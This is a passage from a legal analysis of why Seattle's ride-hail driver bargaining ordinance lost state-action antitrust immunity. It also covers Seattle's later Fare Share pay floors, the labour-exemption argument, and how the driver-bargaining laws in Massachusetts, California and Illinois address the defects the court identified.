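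Under this rule, a challenger can appeal at once when a trial judge dismisses the whole case because the regulator is immune, as Lasnik did. If the judge refuses immunity, the regulator must go through the exchange of evidence and perhaps a trial before it can appeal. It may settle or withdraw its regulation before an appeals court considers whether the state authorised it. So in these circuits, early appeals on immunity will mostly come from cases the regulator won at first. Appeals courts can take immunity away in those cases, but they will seldom have an opportunity to restore it after a trial judge has refused it.

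The pattern makes published appeals a poor guide to how often regulators of new technologies are immune. A challenger who loses at the trial court and does not appeal leaves no appellate opinion. The early stage of the telemedicine, dentistry and solar cases also favoured the challengers, because the courts generally had to accept the facts alleged in their complaints. When a court refused to dismiss a case, the defendants had not yet established immunity, but they might have done so later with better evidence.

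Later cases about new technologies have done little to develop the Seattle ruling on authorisation. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit panel expressly declined to consider clear articulation because a failure of supervision was enough to deny immunity. The full court's opinion a year later was about jurisdiction. When the Ninth Circuit decided the California dental case in 2022, it was bound by its own Seattle ruling, but immunity was no longer the issue on appeal. None of these decisions endorsed or rejected the Seattle panel's distinction between fares and platform fees.

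### Newness, wording or supervision

The five disputes involve different technologies, but the reasons for refusing immunity vary more with the regulator than with the technology.

| Dispute | Restraint on competition | Who imposed it | Problem with immunity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, Seattle | Joint bargaining over platform fees | The city, with drivers and companies setting the price | Authorisation and supervision | Ninth Circuit denied immunity |
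| Telemedicine, Texas | Face-to-face visit before a prescription | A state medical board | Supervision | Trial court let the suit continue |
| Online orthodontics, Georgia | Dentist in the building during scans | A state dental board, with the governor's approval | Supervision | Trial court let the suit continue; appeal dismissed |
| Online orthodontics, California | Alleged campaign of unfounded investigations | Members and staff of a state dental board | Not an issue on appeal | Trial court rejected immunity; Ninth Circuit revived part of the suit |
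| Rooftop solar, Arizona | Extra charge for customers with their own power | A public power district | Uncertain authority under state law | Trial court let the suit continue; appeal dismissed |

The newness of a market does not seem to explain why courts refuse immunity, because they have often refused it to regulators of older businesses too. The Supreme Court refused immunity for wine prices in California, peer review among surgeons in Oregon, title insurance charges in Wisconsin and Montana, and a hospital purchase in Georgia. None of these markets was new, and the Court applied the same two conditions. In the more recent cases, no court gave the age of the market as its reason for refusing immunity, and the Seattle panel said that age was not decisive.

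Of the decisions in the five disputes, only Lasnik's upheld immunity for regulating a new technology, and it stood for nine months. It shows how an older statute could protect such regulation if a court broadly interprets the field the statute covers. Even the panel's narrower reading does not imply that a city would lose immunity by capping the fares passengers pay through an app, although the app is much newer than the statute.

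A lack of supervision best explains the Texas and Georgia rulings. If the Texas board had instead restricted even decades-old walk-in clinics because they took patients from its members' practices, it would still have needed someone outside the profession to review its decision. A new enabling statute that mentioned telephone consultations would not have solved that problem either, since the court never reached the question of authorisation.

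The wording of state law explains the first half of the Seattle ruling and probably the Arizona ruling. It does not fully explain Seattle's defeat, because the panel also required state supervision, which even a 2015 statute naming Uber's fees would not have supplied.

Newness makes both problems more likely. Legislators are less likely to have authorised restrictions on a business they had not seen, and because the Supreme Court disfavours immunity, a regulator will often lose when an old statute is ambiguous. A cheaper way of providing a service also gives established sellers a reason to restrict it, and they can do so when they hold most of the seats on a licensing board. Courts could therefore refuse immunity unusually often in new markets without treating newness as a reason to refuse it.

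The wording of a state law can determine whether it still applies after the technology changes. A statute about "telephone dispatch fees" would have become useless to Seattle when drivers moved to apps, but one about "fees for referring passengers to drivers" could have covered Uber's commission even if legislators had passed it in 1984. To write the second statute, legislators must decide which transaction to exempt from competition, but they need not predict the technology used to carry it out. They face a harder choice when they cannot yet describe the transaction. They can write a broad power and risk a court finding that they never contemplated this use of it, or wait until the new business exists and authorise its regulation then.

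## What the ruling left undecided and what Seattle did next

In May 2018 the Ninth Circuit rejected Seattle's main defence, state-action immunity, but it did not hold that the ordinance violated antitrust law. The panel assumed that joint bargaining over pay was a per se violation because the city had not contested this when it asked Judge Lasnik to dismiss the suit. It sent the case back to him, leaving the two sides to argue about "which mode of antitrust analysis applies".

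The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason for drivers' bargaining could have decided the case. Under the rule of reason, the Chamber's claim that the Sherman Act preempted the ordinance would probably have failed, because *Rice* in effect requires a per se violation. The Chamber would then have had to show that a particular agreement did more harm than good, and no agreement existed.

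After the court denied rehearing in September 2018, Seattle had three main ways to help drivers without state-action immunity, and it had tried all three by the end of 2019. It could take pay out of the bargaining, set drivers' pay itself, or argue that Congress's antitrust exemption for workers' bargaining also covered drivers.

### Whether the per se rule applied

In February 2019 the Chamber and Uber's subsidiary asked Lasnik for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019) argued that no fact about the ride-hail market could matter, because price-fixing is illegal in every industry. It relied on a 1982 Supreme Court decision about Arizona medical societies that had set maximum fees for doctors. In that case the Court refused to justify this per se rule separately for each industry, because the rule exists to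 spare judges a long economic investigation.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Renoting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019), which Lasnik issued on 4 June, postponed a decision on the motion so that the city could gather evidence first. The city hoped to show that Uber's product, quick access to a car and driver at a fixed price, cannot exist unless drivers cooperate to some extent. Courts apply the rule of reason to products of that kind. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to universities' joint limits on televised football, because rival teams must agree on some things to compete at all. It still struck down the limits after examining their effects.

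The football comparison doesn't help Seattle much, because Uber had been selling fixed-price rides in the city for years without any bargaining by drivers. Each driver had to accept Uber's fare for the app to work, but drivers did not have to negotiate Uber's commission together. The city's evidence might have supported a more modest argument that bargaining would have removed less competition than an agreement among petrol stations does, because drivers on the app were already not competing with one another on price. But a court can consider whether the harm would be small only after deciding that the per se rule does not apply.

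### Bargaining without pay

The city first responded to the ruling by changing the ordinance. On 3 December 2018, four days before the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's motion was originally due, the city's lawyers disclosed that the council might remove payments from the subjects of bargaining. According to the Chamber's *Stipulated Motion Regarding Motions and Briefing Schedule* (2018), both sides agreed to wait, although the Chamber already believed the change would not make the ordinance lawful.

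The council voted on the amendment, Council Bill 119427, on 7 January 2019, and it became law four days later. It deleted the duty to bargain over payments and barred the city from making rules that would restore that duty. Vehicle equipment, training, background checks, minimum hours, conditions of work and discipline remained subjects of bargaining. The amendment also removed pay from the factors an arbitrator had to consider.

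The article *Council considers revising ordinance allowing Uber/Lyft drivers to unionize*, on SCC Insight, a site that covers the city council, described the proposal to remove pay from bargaining as cutting the heart out of the ordinance. Drivers probably cared most about pay, and if they couldn't bargain over it, they had less to trade for concessions on other subjects. The amendment also weakened the council's argument that better pay would make drivers safer.

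SCC Insight suggested that the council might be waiting for the state to provide the missing immunity before restoring pay as a subject of bargaining. The legislature had nearly passed a statewide ride-hail bill earlier in 2018, but that bill would not have given drivers bargaining rights or met the Ninth Circuit's conditions for immunity.

Once pay was no longer subject to bargaining, the Chamber argued that the rest of the ordinance amounted to a group boycott, in which competitors pressure a supplier or customer not to deal with their rivals. A certified representative's contract would have applied to every driver at a company, so Uber would have had to turn away anyone who refused its terms. If the contract required 20 hours of work a week, Uber could not have kept a driver who wanted to work ten. The Chamber compared this to a 1942 case in which a fishermen's union made fish processors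 promise not to buy from non-members.

The argument has some force for minimum hours, because full-time drivers could have used such a rule to remove part-time competitors, but much less for brakes or background checks. The ordinance did not require that any agreement set a high minimum, and under *Rice* the possibility that some agreements would be illegal is not enough to strike down a law. Since a 1985 decision that the Chamber's motion does not cite, the Supreme Court has generally reserved per se treatment of boycotts for groups with market power or control of something their rivals need. A union representing all of Uber's Seattle drivers might have had that power, but the Chamber would have had to prove it.

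The Chamber also wanted a ruling on the pay clause the council had just repealed. It pointed out that the city still would not concede that the clause was illegal, had not promised to leave it out in future, and had not updated the rule listing payments as a subject of bargaining. A nine-member council could restore the clause much more easily than a state legislature could pass a new statute. Lasnik never reached this argument.

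### Fare Share

Seattle next moved to regulate the companies directly. In November 2019 the council passed Mayor Jenny Durkan's "Fare Share" plan, which combined a commitment to a minimum pay standard, a tax on ride-hail trips to fund housing and transit, and protection for drivers removed from the apps. Because the city would set the terms itself, as Berkeley had with rents, the plan would involve no agreement among competitors and would not need immunity.

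The law on driver removals, Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125976* (2019), passed 9–0. It applied to companies with more than a million trips starting in Seattle in the most recent quarter. In most cases, a company had to give a driver 14 days' notice and written reasons before blocking the driver's account. The driver could then appeal to a panel of one neutral arbitrator and equal numbers of driver and company representatives. A non-profit Driver Resolution Center, under contract to the city, could represent the driver for free.

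This gave drivers some of what a union contract usually provides, but a driver who had already signed a private arbitration agreement with the company could take a case to the city's panel only if the company consented. The panel could reinstate a driver only for work in Seattle.

The council again relied on the state's 1996 statute on hired cars and reasoned that drivers with more job security would stay longer and drive more safely. The Ninth Circuit had not questioned either point. It had objected to competitors negotiating a price that the statute did not cover, but an appeals panel for individual drivers did not set prices.

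Teamsters Local 117, which had led the campaign for the bargaining ordinance, also helped pass Fare Share. The union expected the pay standard to guarantee at least $16.39 an hour after expenses, the minimum wage for large Seattle employers in 2020. The council waited to set the exact figures until after a study of drivers' earnings.

### The dismissal

The antitrust suit was still open. Lasnik had postponed the summary-judgment motion to November 2019 so that the city could collect evidence, and in December the two sides were disputing whether the Chamber had to produce its members' documents. In January 2020 they agreed to postpone the motion again, to 8 May (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order granting Parties' Stipulated Motion to Renote Summary Judgment Hearing Date*, 2020).

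The parties settled before then. On 10 April 2020 Lasnik signed the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulation and Order for Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2020), which ended the two remaining antitrust claims without awarding fees. Because the dismissal was without prejudice, the Chamber and Uber could bring the claims again.

The city, Uber and Lyft each published an agreed statement, which the city collected in the City of Seattle's *City, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Rasier LLC Agree to Dismiss Collective Negotiations* (2020):

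- The city said it was pleased with the dismissal and "delighted" that the companies would work with it on Fare Share and avoid challenging the plan in court or by ballot measure.
- Uber said it had concerns about parts of the new laws but would support a pay standard equal to the city's minimum wage plus reasonable expenses, provided that the standard preserved drivers' flexibility and its business model.
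- Lyft said the city had not accepted the earnings guarantee it offered in 2019. It expected to cooperate, and saw no need for a legal or ballot challenge "as long as that's the case".

The city described the companies' commitment more firmly than the companies did. Both made their promises conditional on continued cooperation, and neither endorsed a particular pay figure. Still, the bargain is fairly clear. The companies stopped fighting over collective bargaining, which the city was no longer pursuing, and the city got some assurance that they would not immediately fight its pay rules.

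The city's statement still used the present tense, describing the bargaining ordinance as a law that "allows" drivers to negotiate over certain terms. But Jones Day (2020), one of the law firms that represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reported that the city was not enforcing what was left of the ordinance. The Chamber said it could revive the suit if the city tried again to unionise independent contractors.

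The ordinance never produced a bargaining agreement. According to the Chamber, the city never implemented it. The City of Seattle's page about the programme, now marked as historical, records the approval of Local 117 but no certified representative at any company. The courts had stopped the process before the union obtained the driver lists it needed to seek majority support.

### What the pay floors were worth

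In 2020, two teams of researchers studied Seattle drivers' earnings. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, working for the city, estimated that drivers made $9.73 an hour after expenses. A Cornell University team using data from Uber and Lyft put the median at $23.25. The teams disagreed mainly about how much waiting time to count and how much of the cost of a car to attribute to ride-hail work.

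The council passed a pay standard that September. From January 2021, Uber and Lyft had to pay drivers at least 56 cents a minute and $1.33 a mile while carrying a passenger, with a minimum of $5 a trip. A driver who had a passenger for half of each hour would earn $16.80 an hour from the time rate alone, slightly more than the city's 2021 minimum wage of $16.69. The mileage rate was meant to cover the costs of the car.

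In 2022 Washington's legislature passed a statewide law, with support from Uber, Lyft and the Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union. The law set separate pay rates for Seattle and the rest of the state, with yearly increases. It also gave drivers paid sick leave and a way to appeal removal, but no right to bargain collectively. Because the legislature had set the rates itself, any restraint on competition was the state's own and did not need supervision.

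The table applies these rates to the five-mile, fifteen-minute trip used in earlier examples.

| Rule | Time and distance rates | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's 2014 Seattle prices, less a 20 percent commission | Set by Uber | $11.83 |
| Seattle pay standard, 2021 | $0.56 a minute, $1.33 a mile | $15.05 |
| State law, base rates for Seattle | $0.59 a minute, $1.38 a mile | $15.75 |
| State law, base rates elsewhere in Washington | $0.34 a minute, $1.17 a mile | $10.95 |

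Seattle's 2021 floor was worth $3.22 more on this trip than the 2014 arrangement, before adjusting for inflation. A negotiated cut in the commission from 20 to 15 percent would have added only 74 cents. The comparison somewhat overstates the floor's advantage, because a union could have asked for more than five percentage points, and Uber's actual pay in 2020 may have been higher than its 2014 prices imply. But the floor covered every driver on the two large apps, including those who drove too rarely to vote under the 52-trip rule, and it didn't require anyone to collect thousands of signatures first.

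The pay floors did not control the fare or Uber's share of it. On the sample trip, Uber owed a Seattle driver $15.05 in 2021 whether the passenger paid $18 or $30. In 2025, after the floors had taken effect, the Drivers Union estimated that Uber kept 35 percent of the fare. Bargaining could have dealt with Uber's share directly, and would have let drivers choose their own priorities, such as giving up some pay for a better appeals process. Under a legislated floor, drivers who want different terms have to persuade the legislature.

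The pay rules outlasted the bargaining ordinance. When Seattle adopted minimum pay for app-based delivery workers in 2022, it left out ride-hail drivers because they already had a legal minimum, as Fisher Phillips' *Seattle City Council Approves Wage Hike for App-Based Delivery Drivers* explains.

### The labour exemption

The city's third argument, which Lasnik was still considering when the suit ended, would have allowed drivers to bargain over pay without help from the state. Under Section 6 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 federal antitrust statute, "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce", and antitrust law does not forbid labour organisations from pursuing their legitimate aims. Courts read this narrowly, so in 1932 Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act, which barred federal judges from issuing injunctions in most peaceful labour disputes. That Act covers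 disputes about terms of employment even when the two sides are not "in the proximate relation of employer and employee".

The Supreme Court read the two statutes together in 1941 to protect unions that act in their own interest. A union loses this protection if it joins with businesses to control a product market, and people who mainly sell goods cannot gain it by calling their association a union.

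During the appeal, the New York University labour lawyer Samuel Estreicher (2017) argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Samuel Estreicher in Support of Defendants-Appellees* that the 1914 antitrust exemption should apply to Seattle's drivers because they sold only their own work, using an ordinary car, to companies that chose their passengers and set both the fares and their pay. The drivers might be contractors under federal labour law because they chose their own hours and worked without a supervisor beside them. But that law dates from 1935, and Congress excluded contractors from it only in 1947, without changing the 1914 exemption. The two laws can also cover different workers. Estreicher noted that supervisors can form unions without antitrust liability, even though they have no bargaining rights under the 1935 Act.

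The Chamber replied that the exemption protects only organisations of employees. It relied most on the Supreme Court's 1942 fishermen's case, which requires an employer-employee relationship to be "the matrix" of the dispute. It also cited decisions against associations of stitching contractors and of grease peddlers who had joined a union. Finally, it accused Seattle of inconsistency, because the city had limited the ordinance to contractors to avoid federal labour law, which would have displaced a local bargaining scheme for employees, but now wanted the antitrust protection that employees have.

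That accusation has force but does not quite settle the question. If Congress defined protected workers more broadly in 1914 than in 1947, some people can be outside the labour statute and still inside the exemption, and Seattle was entitled to legislate for them. The older cases are also less clear than the Chamber suggests. The fishermen were selling fish rather than their labour. In the stitching case, the Court said that a contractor who had machines, rent, overheads and profits was an entrepreneur and not a labourer, so it considered how the contractor made a living as well as the legal label.

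Lasnik called the city's argument "not frivolous". In a footnote to his June 2019 order, he observed that the Clayton Act refers to the labour of a human being, and that the Supreme Court had held in January, in *New Prime v. Oliveira*, that even the word "employment" covered independent contractors in the early twentieth century. OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2019) presented this as support for a broad exemption, though *New Prime* concerned an arbitration statute. Lasnik had decided only to let the city seek facts about whether drivers sold labour or a product, how much they had invested in cars and training, and how far they controlled the supply of what they sold.

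The main difficulty in treating the drivers as workers is that they supply their own cars. Estreicher considered a car an ordinary possession that people also use for themselves, but the council's own 2019 findings said that many drivers had "taken on debt or invested their savings" to buy or lease vehicles for this work. On balance, someone who drives one car at a price Uber sets still seems closer to a worker than to the owner of a stitching shop, because the investment gives the driver no power over prices or customers. A taxi owner who rents out several cars would have a much weaker claim to be treated as a worker.

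### Jockeys and the agencies

Three years after Lasnik's order, the First Circuit decided a similar question about jockeys in Puerto Rico. The jockeys were independent contractors who earned $20 per race, plus a share of the prize money if they placed well. In 2016 they refused to ride for three days to demand higher pay. An association of horse owners and the racetrack's operator sued them for an illegal boycott, and the trial court ordered them to stop and awarded damages.

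The First Circuit reversed in 2022. It held that the key question was whether the dispute concerned payment for the jockeys' labour, and that their status as contractors did not settle the matter. It distinguished the fishermen's case because the fishermen had been selling a commodity.

The First Circuit's ruling would have helped Seattle considerably, although it does not bind courts in Washington. Jockeys are an easier case because they do not supply the horse, whereas Uber drivers supply their cars. But the drivers had less control over their prices than most contractors, and the First Circuit's question suits a dispute over Uber's commission fairly well if the commission is a deduction from pay. If it is a price that drivers pay for referrals, as Uber's contracts stated, the dispute looks more commercial. *Rice* might also have helped the city, since Seattle arguably needed to show only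 that the exemption covered some of the bargaining the ordinance allowed.

The statutory argument reflects a disagreement about whether drivers who bargain together are a cartel. Those who say they are argue that drivers are separate businesses, that some would accept a higher commission to keep working, and that passengers may end up paying for any gains. The federal agencies took this side in 2017. Crampton and Steingart (2017), in *Uber, Lyft Court Filing Marks New Justice Dept. Initiative*, reported that the agencies' brief was part of an effort by Makan Delrahim, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, to intervene more often in private suits.

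The economist Marshall Steinbaum, then at the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, told The Intercept (2018) that the agencies' position was "galling". *The Feds Side Against Alt-Labor* (Steinbaum 2017) argued that the agencies had let legal formalism get in the way of good policy. Uber already set one commission for thousands of drivers, who could not compete by offering Uber a different rate. On this view, a union would mainly give drivers some power against Uber, which had most of it. This is a good reply to the claim that bargaining destroys competition between drivers over commissions, but it does not rule out harm to passengers.

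The agencies' position moved towards the drivers under President Biden. In February 2022 the Justice Department filed a brief with the National Labor Relations Board in a dispute over whether the Atlanta Opera's make-up artists and hair stylists were employees or contractors. Hansen (2022) cites the brief alongside Biden's 2021 order on competition. In September 2022 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would pursue companies that took advantage of gig workers. Madsen (2024), in *The Gig Worker Question*, links the change to the commission's three Democratic appointees and the administration's pro-labour programme.

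In January 2025 the commission went further, voting three to two to adopt a policy statement that workers' collective bargaining over pay and conditions can be exempt from antitrust law even if the workers are independent contractors. The statement relied partly on the jockeys' case. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, objected to the outgoing majority issuing it days before a new president took office. He became chairman six days after the vote.

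The statement covered only what the commission would prosecute, and a later majority could withdraw it. Seattle's drivers could not have relied on it against the Chamber, because an enforcement policy does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the Chamber had kept its right to sue again.

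## Driver-bargaining laws in Massachusetts, California and Illinois

The Ninth Circuit panel that denied Seattle antitrust immunity in May 2018 also held that federal labour law did not preempt the ordinance. If the Chamber had won on preemption too, federal law would have barred both states and cities from organising bargaining by independent contractors, so no state could have repaired Seattle's scheme.

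Three states have since created bargaining rights for ride-hail drivers. Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2024, California's governor signed one in October 2025, and Illinois followed in August 2026. All three laws expressly authorise joint bargaining over drivers' pay and require a state agency to approve the results, so as written, each corrects both defects the panel found in Seattle's ordinance. No agreement had taken effect under any of the laws by early December 2026.

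### The labour-law claims that Seattle defeated

The National Labor Relations Act has no general clause displacing state and local laws, but the Supreme Court has inferred two kinds of preemption from it, each named after a case. *Machinists* preemption bars states from regulating conduct that Congress meant to leave to "the free play of economic forces". *Garmon* preemption bars them from regulating conduct that the Act protects or prohibits, or arguably does, to prevent interference with the National Labor Relations Board.

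In its *Machinists* argument, the Chamber inferred from the 1947 amendment removing independent contractors from the Act that Congress wanted nobody to regulate their bargaining. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit read the amendment as restoring the ordinary meaning of "employee" after the Supreme Court approved a broad definition in 1944 that included newspaper sellers. The passage of the House report that the Chamber quoted was about supervisors, not contractors.

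The Act also leaves out farm workers, domestic workers and public employees, and states have regulated all three groups. For supervisors, however, a separate clause bars any law from compelling an employer to treat them as employees for collective bargaining, and Congress wrote no such clause for contractors. The panel's reasoning is convincing, since Congress evidently knew how to forbid state bargaining laws when it wanted to.

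The *Garmon* argument failed for lack of evidence. The Chamber said that officials could not apply the ordinance, which excluded employees, without deciding whether drivers were employees, and that this decision belonged to the Board. But the Chamber had to offer some evidence that the drivers might be employees. It took no position on whether they were and only listed disputes then before the Board. The panel held that a question the Board has not yet answered does not by itself preempt local law.

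The Chamber could hardly have argued more strongly that drivers might be employees, since its members Uber and Lyft depended on drivers being contractors. A driver who claimed to be an employee could offer evidence of how far Uber controls fares and dispatch. The panel did not decide how such a case would end. Its ruling binds federal trial courts only in the western states, so it protects California's law, but courts considering the Massachusetts and Illinois laws may be persuaded by it without having to follow it.

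### What would change if drivers were employees

If the National Labor Relations Board and the courts decided that ride-hail drivers were employees, the drivers would organise under federal law. The antitrust exemption for employees' unions would then protect their bargaining without help from a state.

The three state laws would stop covering drivers found to be employees, because each excludes employees from its definition of a driver. California's exclusion applies after a final order of a court or the Board, or when a company declares that a driver is an employee. Illinois's exclusion applies after a court's final order or a company's declaration, but an order of the Board alone is not enough. Massachusetts excludes anyone who is an employee under federal law and does not mention an order, so a party could raise the issue in any dispute under the statute.

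The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that supports the laws, calls this outcome unlikely in *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*. It would require the Trump administration to change its position on drivers and the courts to agree.

Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, asks whether the new laws in Massachusetts, California and Illinois legitimise Uber and Lyft's business model by giving drivers a union without the minimum wage and other protections that employees have. British Columbia instead reclassified platform workers as employees in 2023. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria won a contract in April 2026, before drivers in any of the three US states had one.

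### The words that displace competition

Lawyers noticed soon after the 2018 ruling that states could succeed where Seattle had failed. The employment law firm Jackson Lewis wrote in National Law Review's *Seattle Ordinance Giving Drivers Right to Collectively Bargain Not Preempted by NLRA* (2018) that the labour-law holding might encourage states to copy the ordinance. OnLabor suggested a smaller change, with Washington State authorising its cities to regulate dealings between drivers and companies and adding state supervision. Massachusetts, California and Illinois instead gave the whole process to state agencies. Massachusetts and Illinois had both joined the brief that the State of New York filed in Seattle's support.

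The Massachusetts Legislature's ballot text, *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union*, makes it state policy "to displace competition with regulation of the terms and conditions of work" for drivers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act* uses the same phrase and provides that approved agreements will bind the industry "regardless of the anticompetitive consequences".

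The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) finds that the benefit of negotiated agreements to the state's economy "outweighs the anticompetitive effect of those agreements", but it does not refer to displacing competition. It declares that state-action immunity should cover drivers, their organisations and the companies while they bargain under the Act.

Washington's taxi statutes also had an antitrust clause, but it did not protect Seattle because the statutes regulated passenger fares, not payments between drivers and companies. The new laws make drivers' pay a subject of bargaining, so their declarations of immunity cover the restraint a challenger would attack. California's wording is a little less direct than that of the other two, but its legislature weighed the anticompetitive effect and accepted it, which shows that it plainly foresaw that effect.

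Voters enacted the Massachusetts law by ballot, whereas the Supreme Court usually refers to legislatures in its state-action cases. The difference probably should not matter, because those voters were exercising the state's own lawmaking power, which state-action immunity is meant to respect.

### Rivals at the same table

The new state laws authorise more than Seattle's ordinance did. Seattle's union would have bargained with each company separately, whereas the three states have industry-wide bargaining and let Uber and Lyft form an association to negotiate together. In California, the union can require all the companies to bargain jointly even if they do not form an association.

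Uber and Lyft compete for drivers, so an agreement between them on what to pay would ordinarily be price-fixing by buyers. Bargaining with a union makes the companies less likely to hold pay down, but it does not remove the antitrust problem. The companies therefore need immunity as much as the drivers do, and each statute includes a statement that they should have it.

Massachusetts and Illinois also declare that the federal labour exemption applies. A state's declaration cannot enlarge a federal exemption, but drivers in Massachusetts have a real argument that the exemption covers them, because the First Circuit's ruling on Puerto Rico's jockeys binds federal trial courts there. That ruling protected workers who acted together, and it offers much less protection to two companies that discuss pay with each other.

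### Limits on bargaining over pay

California's law leaves each company in "exclusive control" of matters including its pricing, contract terms and algorithm, and forbids any agreement that interferes with that control. The Illinois law contains nearly the same clause. Both laws also require bargaining over drivers' earnings, which may conflict with this clause.

If Uber keeps $5 of a $20 fare, a contract could guarantee the driver $16 and still let Uber charge the passenger whatever it liked. The contract could instead limit Uber's share to 20 percent. If Uber then raised the fare to $21.33, it would owe the driver $17.06. Uber might say that this limit interferes with its pricing, while the union would say that it only concerns earnings. Whether the statute allows the limit would affect immunity as well as the contract, because the state has not authorised a restraint that its statute forbids.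 A guaranteed amount for each trip, mile or minute looks safer than a limit on Uber's share.

California also limits arbitration over pay. In 2020 its voters passed Proposition 22, which classifies app-based drivers as contractors, on certain conditions, and guarantees them minimum earnings. The 2025 law says that Proposition 22 restricts what the state can impose through arbitration. An arbitrator can therefore make binding recommendations on listed subjects such as paid leave, safety equipment and appeals by drivers removed from the app, but only non-binding ones on pay above the guaranteed minimum. Drivers can get a negotiated raise only if the companies agree. In Massachusetts and Illinois an arbitrator can decide pay, subject to state approval.

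### How many drivers choose the union

All three states decide which drivers are "active" by comparing each driver's rides over six months with the median. Drivers must at least match the median in California and Illinois and exceed it in Massachusetts, so about half of the drivers on each list qualify. The states combine a driver's rides for different companies, so splitting work between Uber and Lyft does not disqualify a driver, as it could have under Seattle's 52-trip rule.

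| | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides in six months needed to enter the count | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Who certifies the union | State employment relations board | Public Employment Relations Board | State panel of the Illinois Labor Relations Board |
| Active drivers' support needed to obtain contact details | 5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Active drivers' support needed for certification without a vote | 25 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
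| Signatures needed if 10,000 drivers enter the count | About 1,250 | About 1,500 | About 1,500 |

In Seattle, a union would have needed 5,001 signatures at a company with 10,000 qualifying drivers. The lower thresholds make it realistic to organise drivers who rarely meet, but they let a small minority choose the representative for everyone.

The states give a union's opponents different chances to force an election. When a union has less than majority support, Massachusetts waits seven days before certifying it, and California waits 30. During that time, a driver can force an election by showing that 25 percent of active drivers in Massachusetts, or 30 percent in California, want no union. Illinois also waits seven days, but only a rival union with 20 percent support can force an election.

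In Massachusetts and Illinois, drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter vote on the negotiated agreement. California leaves ratification to the union's own procedures. The low thresholds are probably more of a political weakness than an antitrust one, because immunity depends on state approval of the restraint, not on how many competitors wanted it. In *Parker*, too, the growers' vote mattered only because the state had made it a condition.

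### Who reviews an agreement

California's review is the most detailed. The general counsel of the Public Employment Relations Board first checks that an agreement covers the required subjects, contains no forbidden terms, advances the law's goals and resulted from fair negotiation or arbitration. The general counsel must also find that the agreement will not have "anticompetitive effects on the industry beyond those contemplated by ...", can demand more information from both sides, and must recommend approval or rejection and explain why in writing. This review normally takes up to 60 days, and the board then has 21 days to issue a final order.

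The competition test is unusual and a little circular. Under the Act, companies are expected to stop competing over some of what they offer drivers, but the Act does not define how much lost competition is too much. The general counsel could still use the test to reject a contract that, for example, made it very expensive for a new company to hire part-time drivers.

In Massachusetts, the Secretary of Labor approves or rejects both negotiated agreements and arbitrators' decisions. Companies, drivers and the union have up to 30 days to comment, and the secretary then has 60 days to decide. When reviewing an arbitrator's decision, the secretary must consider factors that include the cost of living, the companies' ability to pay and the effect on their services. The statute does not clearly apply those factors to an agreement the two sides negotiated themselves. To approve such an agreement,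 the secretary must find that it advances the law's purposes, which are mostly about drivers' pay and settling disputes.

The Illinois Department of Labor has 60 days from submission to review an agreement. It considers the law's purposes, a similar list of factors and the subjects that an agreement must address. The list of subjects includes no standard for judging the terms. For example, a clause on compensation meets the requirement whether it provides $16 or $26 for a given trip.

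None of these standards gives much weight to fares. Passengers could fairly criticize the policy for this, but it is a weak antitrust argument because supervision is supposed to test whether a private agreement fits the state's policy, and a state may decide to put drivers first.

### If the reviewer does nothing

The title insurers in *Ticor* lost state-action immunity because their charges took effect when regulators failed to object. None of the three laws allows an agreement to take effect that way. In Illinois an agreement becomes "effective and enforceable" only when the department approves it, and in California it becomes binding only by a final order of the board.

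The Massachusetts law sets a deadline for the secretary but does not specify what happens if the secretary misses it. Under the law's statement of policy, terms become binding after the secretary finds that they advance the law's purposes, so they should not bind drivers and companies if the secretary fails to act. State-action immunity would be at risk only if the state treated a missed deadline as approval.

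A hurried approval is the more likely problem. Massachusetts and Illinois do not expressly require written reasons for approving an agreement. An official could sign a page stating that the contract served state policy, much as Georgia's governor did with the dental board's rule. In Massachusetts, a court can overturn an arbitrary decision by the secretary, so the secretary has some incentive to give reasons. The Illinois department could solve the problem without a change in the law by publishing its reasons.

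The states also differ in what they can do after approval. The Massachusetts secretary can reopen a decision when market conditions change and rewrite it after taking comments. Decisions last at most three years. In California and Illinois, an agreement lasts three to five years, and neither statute lets the reviewing agency reopen it on its own initiative, whereas Seattle's finance director could at least have withdrawn approval.

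This may matter if pay terms that seemed sensible in 2027 have driven up fares or pushed out a competitor by 2030. In *Midcal* the Supreme Court noted that California did not monitor the wine market. Illinois has promised "ongoing supervision" but given its labour department little power to provide it. A thorough initial review would probably still be enough, because the state would have decided on the particular terms.

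| Seattle's defect | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law did not authorise bargaining over payments between drivers and companies | Corrected | Corrected, though a limit on commissions might conflict with the pricing clause | Corrected, with the same doubt about commissions |
| No state official reviewed the price | Corrected if the secretary examines the merits; the law does not expressly require written reasons | Corrected most fully; the board cannot reopen an agreement on its own | Corrected if the department examines the merits; no express duty to give reasons and no power to reopen |

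The companies' discussions before an agreement reaches the state are harder to supervise. To bargain jointly over pay, Uber and Lyft might exchange figures on driver supply or planned promotions that would also help them coordinate fares. The labour boards can punish a refusal to negotiate in good faith, but the statutes do not direct them to police what the companies tell each other. California also exempts mediators' and arbitrators' meetings from its open-meetings law. California intends immunity to cover the negotiations it authorises, but a court could easily hold that an understanding about fares was not part of them.

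### Companies that did not sign

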